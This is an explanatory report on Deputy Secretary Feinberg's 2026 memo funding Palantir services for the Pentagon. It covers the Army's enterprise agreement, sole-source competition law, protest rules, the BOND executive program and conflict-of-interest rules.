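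The next law could include more money for munitions. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would add money to replace used munitions and could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. That money would not automatically be available for software. If the talks fail and the government shuts down, Palantir could generally keep working on orders the department has already funded, but new orders might have to wait.

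### The Army's enterprise agreement

Once officials have the money, they can probably commit it fastest by placing an order under the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed this agreement on 31 July 2025. The Pentagon published its notice in August, which is probably why Jamison dates the award to that month.

The agreement works like a price list with terms attached. Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) quotes Danielle Moyer, an executive director at Army Contracting Command, as saying that the Army used to ask for a capability and companies would propose a whole package. The new agreement lists products and services separately, with unit prices for different quantities, so an office can buy only the parts it needs. An office that spent the memo's money this way would have to choose items from the list, which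 would require someone to decide what "Palantir services" meant.

Palantir gives larger discounts for larger volumes, and the Army no longer pays fees to resellers. But the $10 billion is a ceiling and, according to the Army's announcement, not a commitment to spend. Moyer said the Army has to buy only a guaranteed minimum, which she didn't disclose. She said the Army could leave "without any repercussions" if a better deal or another competitor came along.

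The Army and other Defense Department agencies can place orders under the agreement. One Army team manages it and delegates ordering authority, so contracting officers elsewhere can buy directly. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, listed Vantage, the Army's intelligence data platform, and "much smaller projects" among the work that would move to the agreement, according to Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). Under the Pentagon's notice, reproduced by HigherGov, the source of funding is settled with each order. Officials can therefore use the agreement to spend the memo's money, but the agreement itself doesn't provide any funding.

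An order within the agreement's scope does not need a new competition, because Palantir is the only company on the agreement. When an agreement includes several companies, officials normally have to give each of them a fair chance at an order. The Army did not hold a competition, although the Pentagon's notice says the Army solicited bids online and received one. The Army's own notice, reposted by the tender site BidNet Direct, announced that it intended to negotiate with Palantir.

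In the same notice, the Army promised that the agreement would "NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs". If the memo's services are a new program, that promise suggests the Army should hold a competition, but the Army did not define a future program, so officials could easily call the work a continuation. The Army also promised to reassess the agreement every 18 to 24 months. The first reassessment is due between the end of January and the end of July 2027, close to the start of Feinberg's second period, so it would be a convenient time to look at what other companies sell.

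### A hypothetical order

In January 2026, a Navy contracting office in Norfolk used the agreement to order a year of "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses" worth up to $64.6 million, according to HigherGov. By early March, the office had obligated $62.7 million, or 97%, although the license year had barely begun.

Suppose that the office in charge of the fictional missile wants a year of Palantir's delay warnings, at a price of $24 million:

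1. Feinberg's instruction reaches the office through the under secretary. The office has only $18 million of suitable 2026 operation and maintenance money.
2. The comptroller finds another $6 million in the same account and reprograms it. The amount is below the threshold for asking Congress.
3. The office chooses items from the agreement's price list, and a budget official certifies that $24 million is available.
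4. A contracting officer checks the price and confirms that the agreement covers the work, then signs the order on 15 September 2026.
5. Palantir bills $2 million after each month of service. An official confirms that the service arrived, and the finance service pays.

| Date | Event | Obligated so far | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2026 | Feinberg's memo | $0 | $0 |
| 1 September 2026 | Comptroller adds $6 million to the office's budget | $0 | $0 |
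| 15 September 2026 | Contracting officer signs the order | $24 million | $0 |
| 31 March 2027 | Finance service has paid six bills | $24 million | $12 million |
| 31 October 2027 | Finance service has paid all twelve bills | $24 million | $24 million |

If a reporter asked on 31 March how much the department had "spent", either $24 million or $12 million would be a correct answer. The order would also run for five and a half months after the memo's first deadline, so officials would have to decide whether its full price counted towards the ceiling.

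A 16-day delay in signing could have held up the software for months. If the contracting officer had taken until 1 October, the office would have had to use 2027 money under the stopgap instead of its 2026 money. If no budget line had paid for this kind of work in 2026, the office could not then have signed the order until Congress passed a full-year budget or made an exception.

### Spending since August

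Offices were already using the agreement regularly before the memo. Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* lists 20 orders from July to December 2025, totaling about $412 million. A single order dated 21 November made up more than 60% of that. Voidly, which republishes federal spending records, identifies it as being for the Maven Smart System, running to May 2029, and shows that it grew from $252.5 million to $270.1 million by late March 2026. Together with the Navy's licenses, these orders bring the total to at least $492 million in the agreement's first eight months, or about 5% of the ceiling.

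The memo's $243.9 million is about half of that total, so a single order of that size would stand out. The Maven order is similar in size, but it came more than eight months before the memo and can't have resulted from it.

Nobody seems to have publicly identified an award made under the memo, though one may well exist. Two Army purchases announced in September fall within the memo's dates. *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the first, $192 million in orders to Palantir and Anduril, another defense technology company, for eight TITAN platforms over 18 months. TITAN is a mobile ground station that helps soldiers find targets with data from many sensors, so it has little to do with late deliveries from weapons factories.

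The second is the $48.1 million ammunition contract that Terrill reported. It is much closer in subject, but Palantir is still developing the software. Feinberg wrote about work that was already producing results, so he probably did not mean this contract.

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that officials have not spent the money. The Pentagon publishes a daily list of contracts worth $7.5 million or more, such as the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for Aug. 20, 2026* (2026). But under its long-standing rules, offices should not announce individual orders under an agreement until the orders exceed the value already announced. The Pentagon announced the full $10 billion in 2025, so officials could order all $243.9 million of services without any of it appearing on the list.

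The public spending database should eventually show unclassified orders, but Defense Department records appear there only after a 90-day delay. On 5 December 2026, orders signed after about 6 September might still have been missing. That gap covers most of September, when officials had the strongest reason to commit 2026 money.

Even a published order may be hard to recognize. The label "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses" gives almost no indication of what the Navy wanted the software for. Officials could also divide the money among many small orders or add it to an existing one, as they did with the $17.6 million increase to the Maven order. Some of the money might never appear under Palantir's name, because the company also works as a subcontractor, and an outside organization paid for its first shipyard trials.

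Other spending may be classified, and a rough comparison with Palantir's revenue suggests that public records are incomplete. Defense One cites data from GovTribe, a contract database, showing $3.2 billion in federal obligations to Palantir since 2024. The company's sales to the US government were growing 90% a year when they reached $809 million in the second quarter of 2026. If they had grown steadily at that rate, they would have totaled about $3.9 billion in the two years to June 2026 alone, or more if growth was slower in the first year. Obligations from before 2024 could explain part of the difference, and subcontracts and classified work probably account for much of the rest.

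The most promising record is an order signed in August or September 2026 and paid for by an office overseen by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The funding office is a better clue than the order's description because contract records usually list it. After the 90-day publication delay, unclassified orders signed by 30 September should be public by about 29 December 2026.

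## When the law allows a purchase without competition

The Pentagon must normally let every capable company compete for a contract. The U.S. Code has required this "full and open competition" since the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. 10 USC 3204 lists seven exceptions, and Feinberg cited none of them in the memo.

Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight pointed The Register to this section, though he acknowledged that Feinberg might only have been asking for ideas. According to The Next Web, he thought the omission suggested that officials either did not know the rule or did not think it needed repeating. The second explanation is more likely, because one of the memo's two recipients runs the office that oversees the department's buying.

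Some purchases fall outside the competition rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) lists orders under an existing agreement, changes within the scope of an existing contract, and "other transactions". Davis and Faturechi's *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used an other transaction for a $281 million consulting deal without bids. That deal was larger than the memo's ceiling, but other transactions are meant mainly for research and prototypes, so they are a poor fit for finished software.

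Buying through the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir is much easier, since orders under it need no new competition. HigherGov lists the Navy's January order of Palantir licenses as sole-source on the ground that only one company could provide what the government was buying, the same ground given for the agreement itself.

The Next Web writes that if the money moves, a contracting officer "has to sign" a written justification naming an exception. That is true of most new sole-source contracts, but probably not of an order within the scope of this agreement. So if no such document appears, that won't prove officials broke the law.

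### The seven exceptions

For a new contract, officials would need one of the exceptions in the current statute, which PolicyRisk's *Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures* reproduces:

| Exception | What officials must show | Fit with the memo's stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Only one source, or only a few | Nobody else can meet the need | Possible, as follow-on work |
| Urgency | Inviting everyone would seriously injure the United States | Weak, and only for the first period |
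| Mobilization, research or expert services | The government must keep a particular supplier or expert available | Weak |
| International agreement | A treaty or a paying foreign government requires it | None |
| Another statute | A law names the supplier or the agency to buy through | None |
| National security | Revealing the need would be dangerous | Weak |
| Public interest | The head of the agency decides so and tells Congress | Possible, but Feinberg is not the head |

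The first exception covered 73% of the almost $271 billion that agencies committed under all seven exceptions in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Feinberg called Palantir's support "valuable", which is a much weaker claim than that nobody else could provide it. The Pentagon's version of the exception also covers needs that only a few companies can meet. If only three companies sold suitable software, officials could invite just those three to bid.

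A rule for follow-on contracts would help Feinberg more. Officials may treat the original supplier of "highly specialized services" as the only source if switching would probably cause unacceptable delays or duplicate substantial costs that the government would not recover through competition. The rule might cover a continuation of work Palantir was already doing, but it would be much harder to apply to weapons that Palantir's software had never covered.

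The follow-on rule is in some tension with the preference for commercial products. Feinberg's defenders would need the software to be ordinary enough to count as commercial and the service to be specialized enough to meet the follow-on rule. Both could be true if Palantir's engineers had built a specialized service on a widely sold product, but officials would have to show that.

If officials cited the missile shortage to claim urgency, they would have to show that inviting every company to offer *software* would seriously harm the country, which is different from showing that it needs missiles quickly. Judges give agencies a lot of discretion in judging urgency. After a tornado in Kentucky, companies that wanted to clear the debris argued that natural disasters are too common to be "unusual". The Court of Federal Claims rejected this because the test is whether the agency's need is unusual.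 A rival of Palantir that argued that wars always use up missiles might lose for the same reason.

Even for an urgent purchase, officials must ask for offers from as many companies as practicable. The contract can't last longer than they need to meet the emergency and arrange a competition, and it can't exceed one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances. The memo's first period is just under eight months, but the second is 21 months. Feinberg also wrote that Palantir was helping to "improve efficiencies", which does little to suggest an emergency.

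Federal urgent awards rose from $4 billion in all of fiscal 2025 to $18.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Legis1's summary of the Congressional Research Service's report. Almost all of the increase came from the Department of Homeland Security, so it is weak evidence about the Pentagon's use of such awards.

The industrial mobilization exception allows a purchase without competition to keep the company that receives the contract available as a supplier. The Pentagon once used it to give a shipyard the repair of the USS Mesa Verde, arguing that the yard needed the revenue to stay in business. Although the memo is about weapons factories, the contract would go to Palantir, which made about $1.1 billion in profit in a single quarter. A struggling maker of rocket motors would have a far better claim to the exception than Palantir, which supplies the software that reports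 late motors.

The national security exception applies when describing the need would be dangerous, not whenever the work is classified. Officials could omit from the public notice any details an adversary would want, such as which American missiles are late and why, and show them only to companies with security clearances.

Public interest is the broadest ground. The head of the agency must personally sign the decision and notify Congress at least 30 days before the award. On the statute's plain wording, that would be Hegseth or the secretary of a military service. Each purchase normally needs its own decision, but through fiscal 2028 Congress has made an exception for contracts related to building stocks of critical munitions and to supporting Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel. It would be a stretch to argue that software for finding munitions delays is "related", and the memo's second period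 runs three months past the end of fiscal 2028.

### What the justification contains and who approves it

For most sole-source contracts, the contracting officer must sign a written justification and certify that it is accurate and complete. It has to include:

- a description of what the agency needs
- the exception, and the reasons it applies
- a finding that the price will be fair and reasonable
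- the market survey, or the reason there wasn't one
- any companies that expressed interest in writing
- any steps the agency may take to allow competition next time.

Feinberg's memo would give a contracting officer a rough description of the need and perhaps part of an argument that the follow-on rule applies. She would have to find the rest elsewhere. She also can't judge whether the memo's $243.9 million ceiling is a fair price without knowing what it buys.

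A more senior official must then approve the justification. Congress raised the dollar limits for this approval in December 2025, but the regulation that contracting officers use still had older limits when the Congressional Research Service described it in June 2026. The U.S. Code's *Use of procedures other than competitive procedures* gives the limits from before the change.

| Approving official | Statute before December 2025 | Statute now | Regulation, for the Pentagon, in June 2026 |
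|---|---|---|---|
| Competition advocate | $500,000 to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million | $900,000 to $20 million |
| Head of the procuring activity | $10 million to $75 million | $100 million to $500 million | $20 million to $150 million |
| Senior procurement executive | Over $75 million | Over $500 million | Over $150 million |

A single $243.9 million contract would need approval from the head of the procuring activity (the organization doing the buying) under the new statute, and from an official one level higher under the regulation. Both sets of limits can be in use at once because, as Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* explains, some parts of the December law take effect only when officials rewrite the regulations, which can take two to four years or longer. The department may already have adopted the higher limits through one of its temporary departures from the rules.

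The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment can act as the senior procurement executive for the whole Defense Department, though the military services have their own. If one of the department's central agencies bought the software under the older limits, the official approving the purchase without competition could be the same one Feinberg had told to fund Palantir. The new limits avoid this by giving the decision to someone more junior, but that person might find it even harder to refuse the deputy secretary.

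If officials split the work into three contracts of $81.3 million each, the statute would require approval only from a competition advocate, an official whose job is to challenge barriers to competition. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* says the higher limits benefit contractors, presumably because approval is quicker at a lower level.

Congress changed who approves a sole-source contract but kept the same seven exceptions that allow one. The Trump administration's 2026 changes to the acquisition rules can't add an eighth, because a regulation cannot override a statute.

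The agency must publish the justification within 14 days of the award, or within 30 days if it relied on urgency. It can black out trade secrets and other exempt information. It must keep the document online for at least 30 days, so a justification posted in mid-October could legally be gone by mid-November.

### Poor planning and expiring money

The statute bars an agency from justifying a sole-source contract on the basis of its own "lack of advance planning" or concerns about the amount of money it has available for buying.

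Officials may not cite concerns about funding to justify a purchase without competition, and the traditional text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives expiring funds as an example. This rule is relevant to August and September 2026, when officials had good reason to commit 2026 funds before they expired and the stopgap began. They could sign a contract quickly to save the money, but they would need a different justification for skipping competition.

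The rule that poor planning can't justify skipping a competition applies mainly to the second period. Feinberg wrote in August 2026 that Palantir might need more money from April 2027. If officials did nothing until March and then said they had no time for a competition, the lack of time would be their own fault.

Officials would have a better excuse for buying without competition if they had started a competition at once. The Army's six-week ammunition competition was unusually fast for a large purchase. A GAO study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Pentagon's competitive contracts took an average of 31 days from solicitation to award, but high-value ones took 322. If officials had issued a solicitation on the day of the memo, an average high-value competition would have ended on 22 June 2027, 83 days after the first period ended.

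A common solution is a bridge contract, a short sole-source award that keeps the existing supplier working until the competition ends. At the memo's maximum daily rate, 83 more days of Palantir's services would cost about $85 million. Those 83 days would cover the gap until a winner was ready, though a new supplier might need more time to take over. The need for a bridge wouldn't explain paying Palantir without a competition until the end of 2028.

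### The Maven notice of 2023

The Pentagon has already published one document naming Palantir as the only suitable supplier for Maven. It appeared in May 2023, a year before the $480 million contract, to justify a $13 million software purchase for the Maven Smart System. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) quotes parts of the redacted text.

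The purchase followed a $91.2 million Palantir contract on Project Maven that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. The market research included "recurring meetings with AI thought leaders", among them chief executives of data-labeling companies. Officials redacted the names of those companies and of the company that did the research. Poulson infers from other notices that Thundercat Technology, which resells other companies' products to the government, did the research.

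This research sounds thin, at least in the quoted parts. Data-labeling companies prepare the images that computer-vision models learn from. Their executives may know a lot about AI, but they are not the obvious people to ask whether another company could replace Palantir's software. Testing the rival systems on the same data would have been more useful. The redacted passages may describe such a test.

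According to the notice, "the current competing systems" did not meet the requirement because they lacked connections to other data. They would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional integrations. Officials also redacted what those integrations would have covered.

So the officials knew of competing systems. They seem to have chosen Palantir at least partly because it already had connections that the others would have to build. The government had presumably paid for some of those connections under the earlier contract. The choice may have been sensible, since military users could hardly have waited while a new company connected hundreds of data sources. But "dozens, if not hundreds" is a loose estimate. If each connection cost $100,000, 24 of them would cost $2.4 million, well below the $13 million price of the contract, and 300 would cost $30 million, more than twice that price.

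A justification for the memo's services could easily use the same argument, with missile makers' records in place of battlefield data. The details to check in that justification are the number of connections, the cost of each, and who owns them.

### Could another company do the work?

Palantir has plausible rivals for this kind of analysis. Govini sells software called Ark, which combines government and commercial data to help defense officials manage suppliers, parts and purchases. Exiger's software maps a company's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, and flags risks such as a factory's financial trouble or dependence on China.

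Whether either of them could replace Palantir depends on how officials write the requirement:

| Requirement | Plausible suppliers |
|---|---|
| Warn of missile suppliers that may fail or depend on China | Exiger, Govini, Palantir |
| Show which parts are late for 14 weapons, using contractors' own schedules | Palantir, perhaps Govini, perhaps others |
| Keep the existing Palantir models running without interruption | Palantir |

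Feinberg's stated purpose is closest to the second requirement. Palantir may well be the strongest candidate, because Foundry was designed to connect companies' internal records and some defense manufacturers already use it. Exiger is better known for analyzing risks from outside a company, which would not necessarily show that a motor will arrive on day 400. But being the strongest candidate would not make Palantir the only possible supplier, and officials are supposed to find the best one by comparing offers.

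If officials have a good reason to write the third requirement, it would be the cost and delay of changing, and the honest way to argue that is under the follow-on rule.

Before using the only-one-source exception, an agency generally has to publish a notice of its plan and consider any company that replies. For a job-training center in Kentucky, the Labor Department gave companies eight days to reply, but it signed its justification the day after publishing the notice and awarded the contract to the existing operator before the eight days were over. GAO upheld a rival's protest, although it accepted that the center had to keep running without interruption.

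A rival could use Feinberg's memo to make a similar complaint. If officials published a notice inviting other companies to come forward, Govini might reasonably question whether they would consider its reply, since the deputy secretary had already named Palantir. To defend the award, officials would need a record showing that they had seriously examined Govini's software.

### The cost of changing suppliers

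An agency that uses one company's data platform for several years finds it harder to switch suppliers, which economists call lock-in. Its engineers have mapped thousands of records onto the company's data model, and its staff have learned the company's screens and built their daily work around custom workflows. Switching would mean repeating much of this work.

Suppose the fictional missile office from earlier sections pays Palantir $24 million a year and a rival offers an equally good service for $20 million. All the numbers are invented:

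| Cost of changing suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the data connections and model | $5 million |
| Rebuild custom workflows | $2 million |
| Retrain staff | $1 million |
| Keep paying Palantir for three months while the new system starts | $6 million |
| **Total** | **$14 million** |

The rival saves the office $4 million a year, so the office needs three and a half years to recover the $14 million in duplicated cost. Over the 21 months of the memo's second period, it would save $7 million, for a net loss of $7 million. Over five years, it would save $20 million, for a net gain of $6 million. A contracting officer could therefore say that competition would or would not recover the duplicated cost, depending on which period they chose.

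The $14 million includes only new spending. Money the office has already paid Palantir should not count as duplicated cost, because the office cannot recover it whichever company it chooses.

The office can also lower the cost of leaving. If its contract gave it the right to export the data model in a form the rival could reuse, and this saved $4 million, the office would recover its costs in two and a half years instead. An agency could list this kind of step in the last part of a justification, which covers how to allow competition next time.

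A competition can save money even if the office stays with Palantir. If the rival's offer led Palantir to cut its price by 10%, the office would save $4.2 million over 21 months without rebuilding anything. Officials can easily overlook this saving because, under the follow-on rule, they consider what would happen if another company won.

Lock-in also tends to grow, because each extra year of custom workflows makes switching suppliers more expensive. A small sole-source purchase can therefore help to justify a larger one. This is less worrying if the first purchase was competitive, since rivals had a fair chance to become the supplier that is hard to replace. Nobody outside the department knows whether rivals had that chance for the services in the memo.

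Agencies can also move new work onto a platform they already use. Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a long-standing Palantir customer, canceled a planned competition of that value for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system onto Foundry. The justification, published on 7 October 2026, gave no price, schedule or reason for selecting Palantir. The agency may have saved money by using a platform it knew, but the document doesn't show whether it did.

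### How common sole-source awards are

Sole-source spending is a normal part of federal buying. In fiscal 2025, agencies committed almost $278 billion of their $793 billion in contracts, or 35%, without full and open competition. That share has stayed between 31% and 38% since fiscal 2015.

Reports on the memo used a different statistic, the share of all awards that were sole-source, which rose to 14.8% in the first half of 2026 from 12.6% a year earlier. The figures come from Washington Technology's *Sole-source awards are down, but their share of the pie is not* (2026), which analyzes data from the contract database GovTribe. They cover 1 January to 29 July, slightly more than half a year, and are based on the number of awards, not their dollar value.

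The sole-source share of awards rose from 12.6% in the 2025 period to 14.8% a year later because competitive awards fell faster than sole-source awards. The total number of awards fell 32%, while the number of sole-source awards fell 20%. Measured in dollars, the sole-source share fell from 25.3% to 23.3%, so it would be misleading to cite the 14.8% as evidence that more federal money is being awarded without competition.

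Even the increase in the count is uncertain. Defense records appear after a 90-day delay, so the 2026 data probably lacked most Pentagon awards after April, while the 2025 data was complete. Washington Technology acknowledges that defense reporting lags. The missing awards could raise or lower the share.

Roughly half of Palantir's $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024 came through sole-source awards, Defense One reports, citing GovTribe data. That is well above the government-wide shares of 23% and 35%, though those two figures cover different periods and probably count competition differently. The 14.8% figure is not comparable because it isn't a share of dollars.

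Palantir's share doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. It may partly reflect how well the company's products work, since agencies often renew software they like. It may also reflect lock-in, and the data aren't enough to tell the two apart.

### Who could protest, and when

Nobody can protest the memo itself, because it is neither a solicitation nor a contract. Once officials announce a purchase, only an "interested party" can protest, meaning an actual or possible bidder with a direct economic interest in the result. Govini or Exiger might qualify, but the Project On Government Oversight, a taxpayer or a member of Congress would not.

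A company can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims, as Palantir has done against the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency. GAO is quicker and cheaper than the court. A protest there can automatically pause the award or the work, while a company that goes to court has to persuade a judge to order a pause. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its advice. GAO reported that in fiscal 2026 agencies fully implemented all its recommendations and that it decided every protest within 100 days, apart from extensions for the government shutdown.

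A rival may learn of a purchase too late to get the work paused. A company generally has ten days to protest to GAO after it learns of the grounds for a protest. But once officials have awarded a contract without competition, work normally pauses automatically only if GAO notifies the agency of the protest within ten days of the award. The agency has 14 days to publish its justification, so a company that first hears of the purchase from that document could still protest in time, but Palantir could keep working while GAO considered the case. The safest course for a rival is to answer the agency's earlier notice and protest before the award.

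The 100 days GAO has to decide a protest is also long compared with the memo's first period. If a company protested on 5 December 2026, GAO would have until 15 March 2027, about two weeks before that period ends. A contract signed in September would be largely complete by then if Palantir had kept working.

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write rules against baseless protests by existing suppliers. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that when an existing supplier protests, a contracting officer will be able to withhold up to 5% of what it earns because of the pause. The supplier will lose this money if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis. The rule would not affect a newcomer challenging Palantir. If the department later chose another supplier, the rule could discourage Palantir from protesting just to keep its own contract running.

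If the department placed an order under the Army's enterprise agreement, rivals would have much less to challenge. It is too late to object to the agreement itself, so their main argument would be that the order went beyond what the agreement covers. To argue that, they would need to know what the department had ordered, which public records may not show.

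## Business executives in Pentagon buying, and conflicts of interest

Two sources told DefenseScoop that Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a program that brings business executives into military buying, had influenced Feinberg's memo. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of those executives, so outsiders, including any company that wants to challenge the purchase, can't check whether any of them had worked for Palantir or owned its stock.

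### How BOND works

Feinberg created BOND, and Hegseth announced it on 13 February 2026. According to the department's news release, *Department Seeks Counsel of Industry Leaders to Advance Arsenal of Freedom* (Lopez, 2026), more than 70 former corporate officers were already taking part, and the department wanted about 250 executives. Hegseth named Apple, Ford, Microsoft and Tesla among their former employers.

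The executives work with five parts of the department, including the memo's two recipients, the acquisition and sustainment office and the comptroller. They could therefore have helped shape Feinberg's instruction and then helped carry it out, though there is no evidence that anyone did both.

Feinberg told The Wall Street Journal that the Pentagon's acquisition staff were "terrific" but "not operational manufacturing people", according to Raw Story's *Trump’s billionaire Pentagon deputy defiant after he's confronted with corruption claims* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for BOND, because someone who has managed a car plant may well notice a bottleneck that a budget official would miss.

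Critics object that executives bring their companies' interests with them. Responsible Statecraft's *Elite corporate 'patriots' parachute into Pentagon at taxpayers' peril* compares BOND with an older program that sent military officers to work in companies for a year. The officers were supposed to return with ideas for reform, but one who had worked at SpaceX urged the government to give SpaceX more contracts. If a year at a company can lead an officer to adopt its view, a career there might more easily lead an executive to do the same, even one who owns none of its stock.

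BOND also hosts meetings with companies. In Breaking Defense's *Feinberg requested defense industry board members for briefing*, a department official said that some defense companies' board members had met officials through the program. Feinberg had asked large firms to send their directors to the Pentagon, partly to show them how serious the military threats were. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, supported the idea and expected the directors to raise their own concerns.

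### The executives' pay and powers

The executives' legal status and pay are unclear. A job notice on USAJOBS, the government's hiring site, calls them "industry advisors" and places BOND under the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, but does not give their pay. In its release, the department invited executives to "volunteer", which could mean working without pay or just offering to serve.

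It is also unclear whether they must leave their companies first. Lopez's release describes the first 70 as former officers, but the law firm Baker Botts advised companies considering BOND to check for conflicts that could arise from "embedding personnel" in the department. The firm seems to have expected some participants to keep their jobs.

Their status matters because different ethics rules apply to different kinds of adviser:

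| Possible status | Role in government decisions | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Can take part | Federal recusal law; senior officials file public disclosures |
| Special government employee, expected to work no more than 130 days a year | Can take part, with or without pay | Federal recusal law; disclosures are often confidential |
| Contractor's employee | Can advise | Mostly the terms of the contract |

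The department requested $88 million for BOND in fiscal 2027. That works out to $352,000 for each of 250 executives, but the program also has to pay for staff and support contracts, so the figure is not a salary.

Nothing published gives a BOND executive the power to choose a supplier. But an adviser can have a lot of influence earlier by deciding which problem or which company's product to bring to Feinberg. The executives' role also seems to go beyond occasional advice. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that executives would be "part and parcel of the work we are doing", according to GovCIO Media's *War CIO Seeks Private Partners to Help Modernize Acquisition*.

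### The Economic Defense Unit

On 12 August, the day DefenseScoop viewed the memo, David Alfonso announced on LinkedIn that he had become BOND's deputy director. He reports to George Kollitides, who runs the Economic Defense Unit.

Feinberg formally set up this unit in a two-page memo that reporters obtained in April, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD officially launches new Economic Defense Unit to mesh military aims with* (2026). The unit's job is to use economic tools, such as investment, purchasing and trade policy, to strengthen the United States against its adversaries. It also advises Pentagon leaders on modern contracting. The unit sits within the acquisition and sustainment office for administrative purposes, but its director reports to Feinberg, so BOND's advice can reach him through few intermediaries.

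The department asked for $593 million for the unit in fiscal 2027. In Axios' *Pentagon's "Deal Team Six" has big-money ambitions* (2026), Kollitides said some of the money would go toward "motivating defense contractor output", studying what the country lacks and hiring experts. This is close to the purpose Feinberg gave for funding Palantir. Some of the memo's money may have been meant to come from the unit, but nobody has reported this.

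Congress had already provided $500 million for the department's economic competition work in 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to establish the unit in law. Without such a law, a later deputy secretary could more easily reorganize or close it.

Kollitides has worked closely with Feinberg for years, and his own business ties have drawn scrutiny. He was a longtime partner at Alvarez & Marsal Capital, an investment firm. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*, found that a securities filing still listed him as a senior adviser there in April 2026, months after he joined the Pentagon. In June, the department signed the $281 million no-bid deal mentioned earlier, which hired a consulting firm affiliated with Alvarez & Marsal Capital to advise Kollitides' own office. The consulting firm also had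 an earlier deal worth $67 million. Kollitides left the investment firm after the reporters began looking into his finances.

A spokeswoman for the investment firm said its staff had no part in running the consulting business, according to Raw Story. Even so, it is hard to see why he should have kept a position at one firm while his office took advice from the other. The case does not involve Palantir, but it is a good reason to ask how BOND handles conflicts of interest, since BOND's deputy director reports to Kollitides.

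### How BOND may have influenced the memo

An unnamed department official gave DefenseScoop an account that fits what its two sources said. The official said the memo "reflects our broader operational-level engagements hosted by" BOND. Neither account explains what BOND did. There are at least three possibilities:

- A BOND executive recommended Palantir, perhaps after using its software at another company.
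- Palantir's own leaders made their case at a meeting that BOND hosted.
- Missile makers told BOND that the software was helping them.

The official's words "engagements" and "hosted" suggest meetings with companies more than advice from one executive. Which companies attended would matter a lot. Praise from missile makers would be fairly good evidence that the software worked, especially if they had no financial tie to Palantir. Palantir's own account would be weaker evidence because the company is selling the software.

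No published source names a BOND participant with ties to Palantir. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, is also an Army officer, but he joined through Detachment 201, a separate program that swore in four technology executives. His commission is not evidence that he had any part in the memo.

The lack of a known link is only weak evidence that none existed. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that the company had hired veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. With so many former officials at Palantir, some BOND executives or staff may well have known people there. Knowing someone at the company is much less serious than owning its stock, but the department could easily say whether either was true.

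### The department's defense

The same official said the department "routinely issues similar funding and planning memos" about many companies. The official said these memos bring the companies and the department together so that weapons arrive sooner, but gave no examples. The Next Web noted in August that the department had not published any of the others.

The other Feinberg documents that reporters have described are poor comparisons for the memo. His March letter on Maven also concerned a Palantir product. In August he sent defense companies a demand for faster weapons deliveries, but he asked them to provide plans and put in more of their own money.

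A memo to fund Lockheed Martin's PAC-3 interceptors would not help the department's case much either. It would name a company, but also a product that the department had already chosen and that only one company makes. To show that the Palantir memo was routine, the department would need to produce others that named a company and an amount but no product. It could black out the amounts if they were sensitive. Two or three such memos about companies with no political connections would make favoritism a less likely explanation, although the practice might still be bad.

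### What counts as a conflict of interest

An official has a conflict of interest when her private interests could affect how she does her public job. The interest may be stock, a relative's income or a job she hopes to get. The conflict exists even if she would make the right decision, so the usual remedy is to keep her out of the decision rather than judge her motives afterwards.

Suppose an official in the fictional missile office owns $50,000 of Palantir stock, and her boss asks her to review the company's contract. If she tells him about the stock and steps aside (recusal), she has handled the conflict properly. If she does the review anyway, she has probably broken the law, even if she recommends a rival. If she steers the contract to Palantir in return for money, that is corruption, the abuse of public office for private gain.

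An official can be politically close to a company without profiting from its contracts. She may share its views, know its founder or support the same candidate. This closeness can still lead to bad purchases, because people tend to trust their friends' products. But the recusal law deals with financial interests, so it would not require her to step aside.

The main federal law on recusal, section 208 of Title 18, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract, that would affect their own finances. The ban also applies if the matter would affect the finances of an official's spouse, minor children, outside employer or any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. Regulations have long made an exception for small holdings, including up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in a company. Agencies can grant waivers in some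 other cases.

Under a separate regulation on the appearance of a conflict of interest, an official who worked for a company within the past year should normally stay out of its contracts unless the agency approves, even if he has sold all his stock. This rule would apply to a BOND executive who had recently left Palantir, if he was legally a government employee.

Senior officials and most political appointees must also disclose their assets publicly, usually in broad ranges instead of exact amounts. They must report stock trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws meant to expose conflicts* (2026). The president and vice president must file disclosures too, but the recusal law does not apply to them.

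### Feinberg's finances

The Next Web reports that Feinberg's disclosures do not list Palantir. It also found no Palantir stock in the latest 13F filing by Cerberus, the investment firm he co-founded. A 13F is a quarterly list of a large investor's holdings in US-listed stocks.

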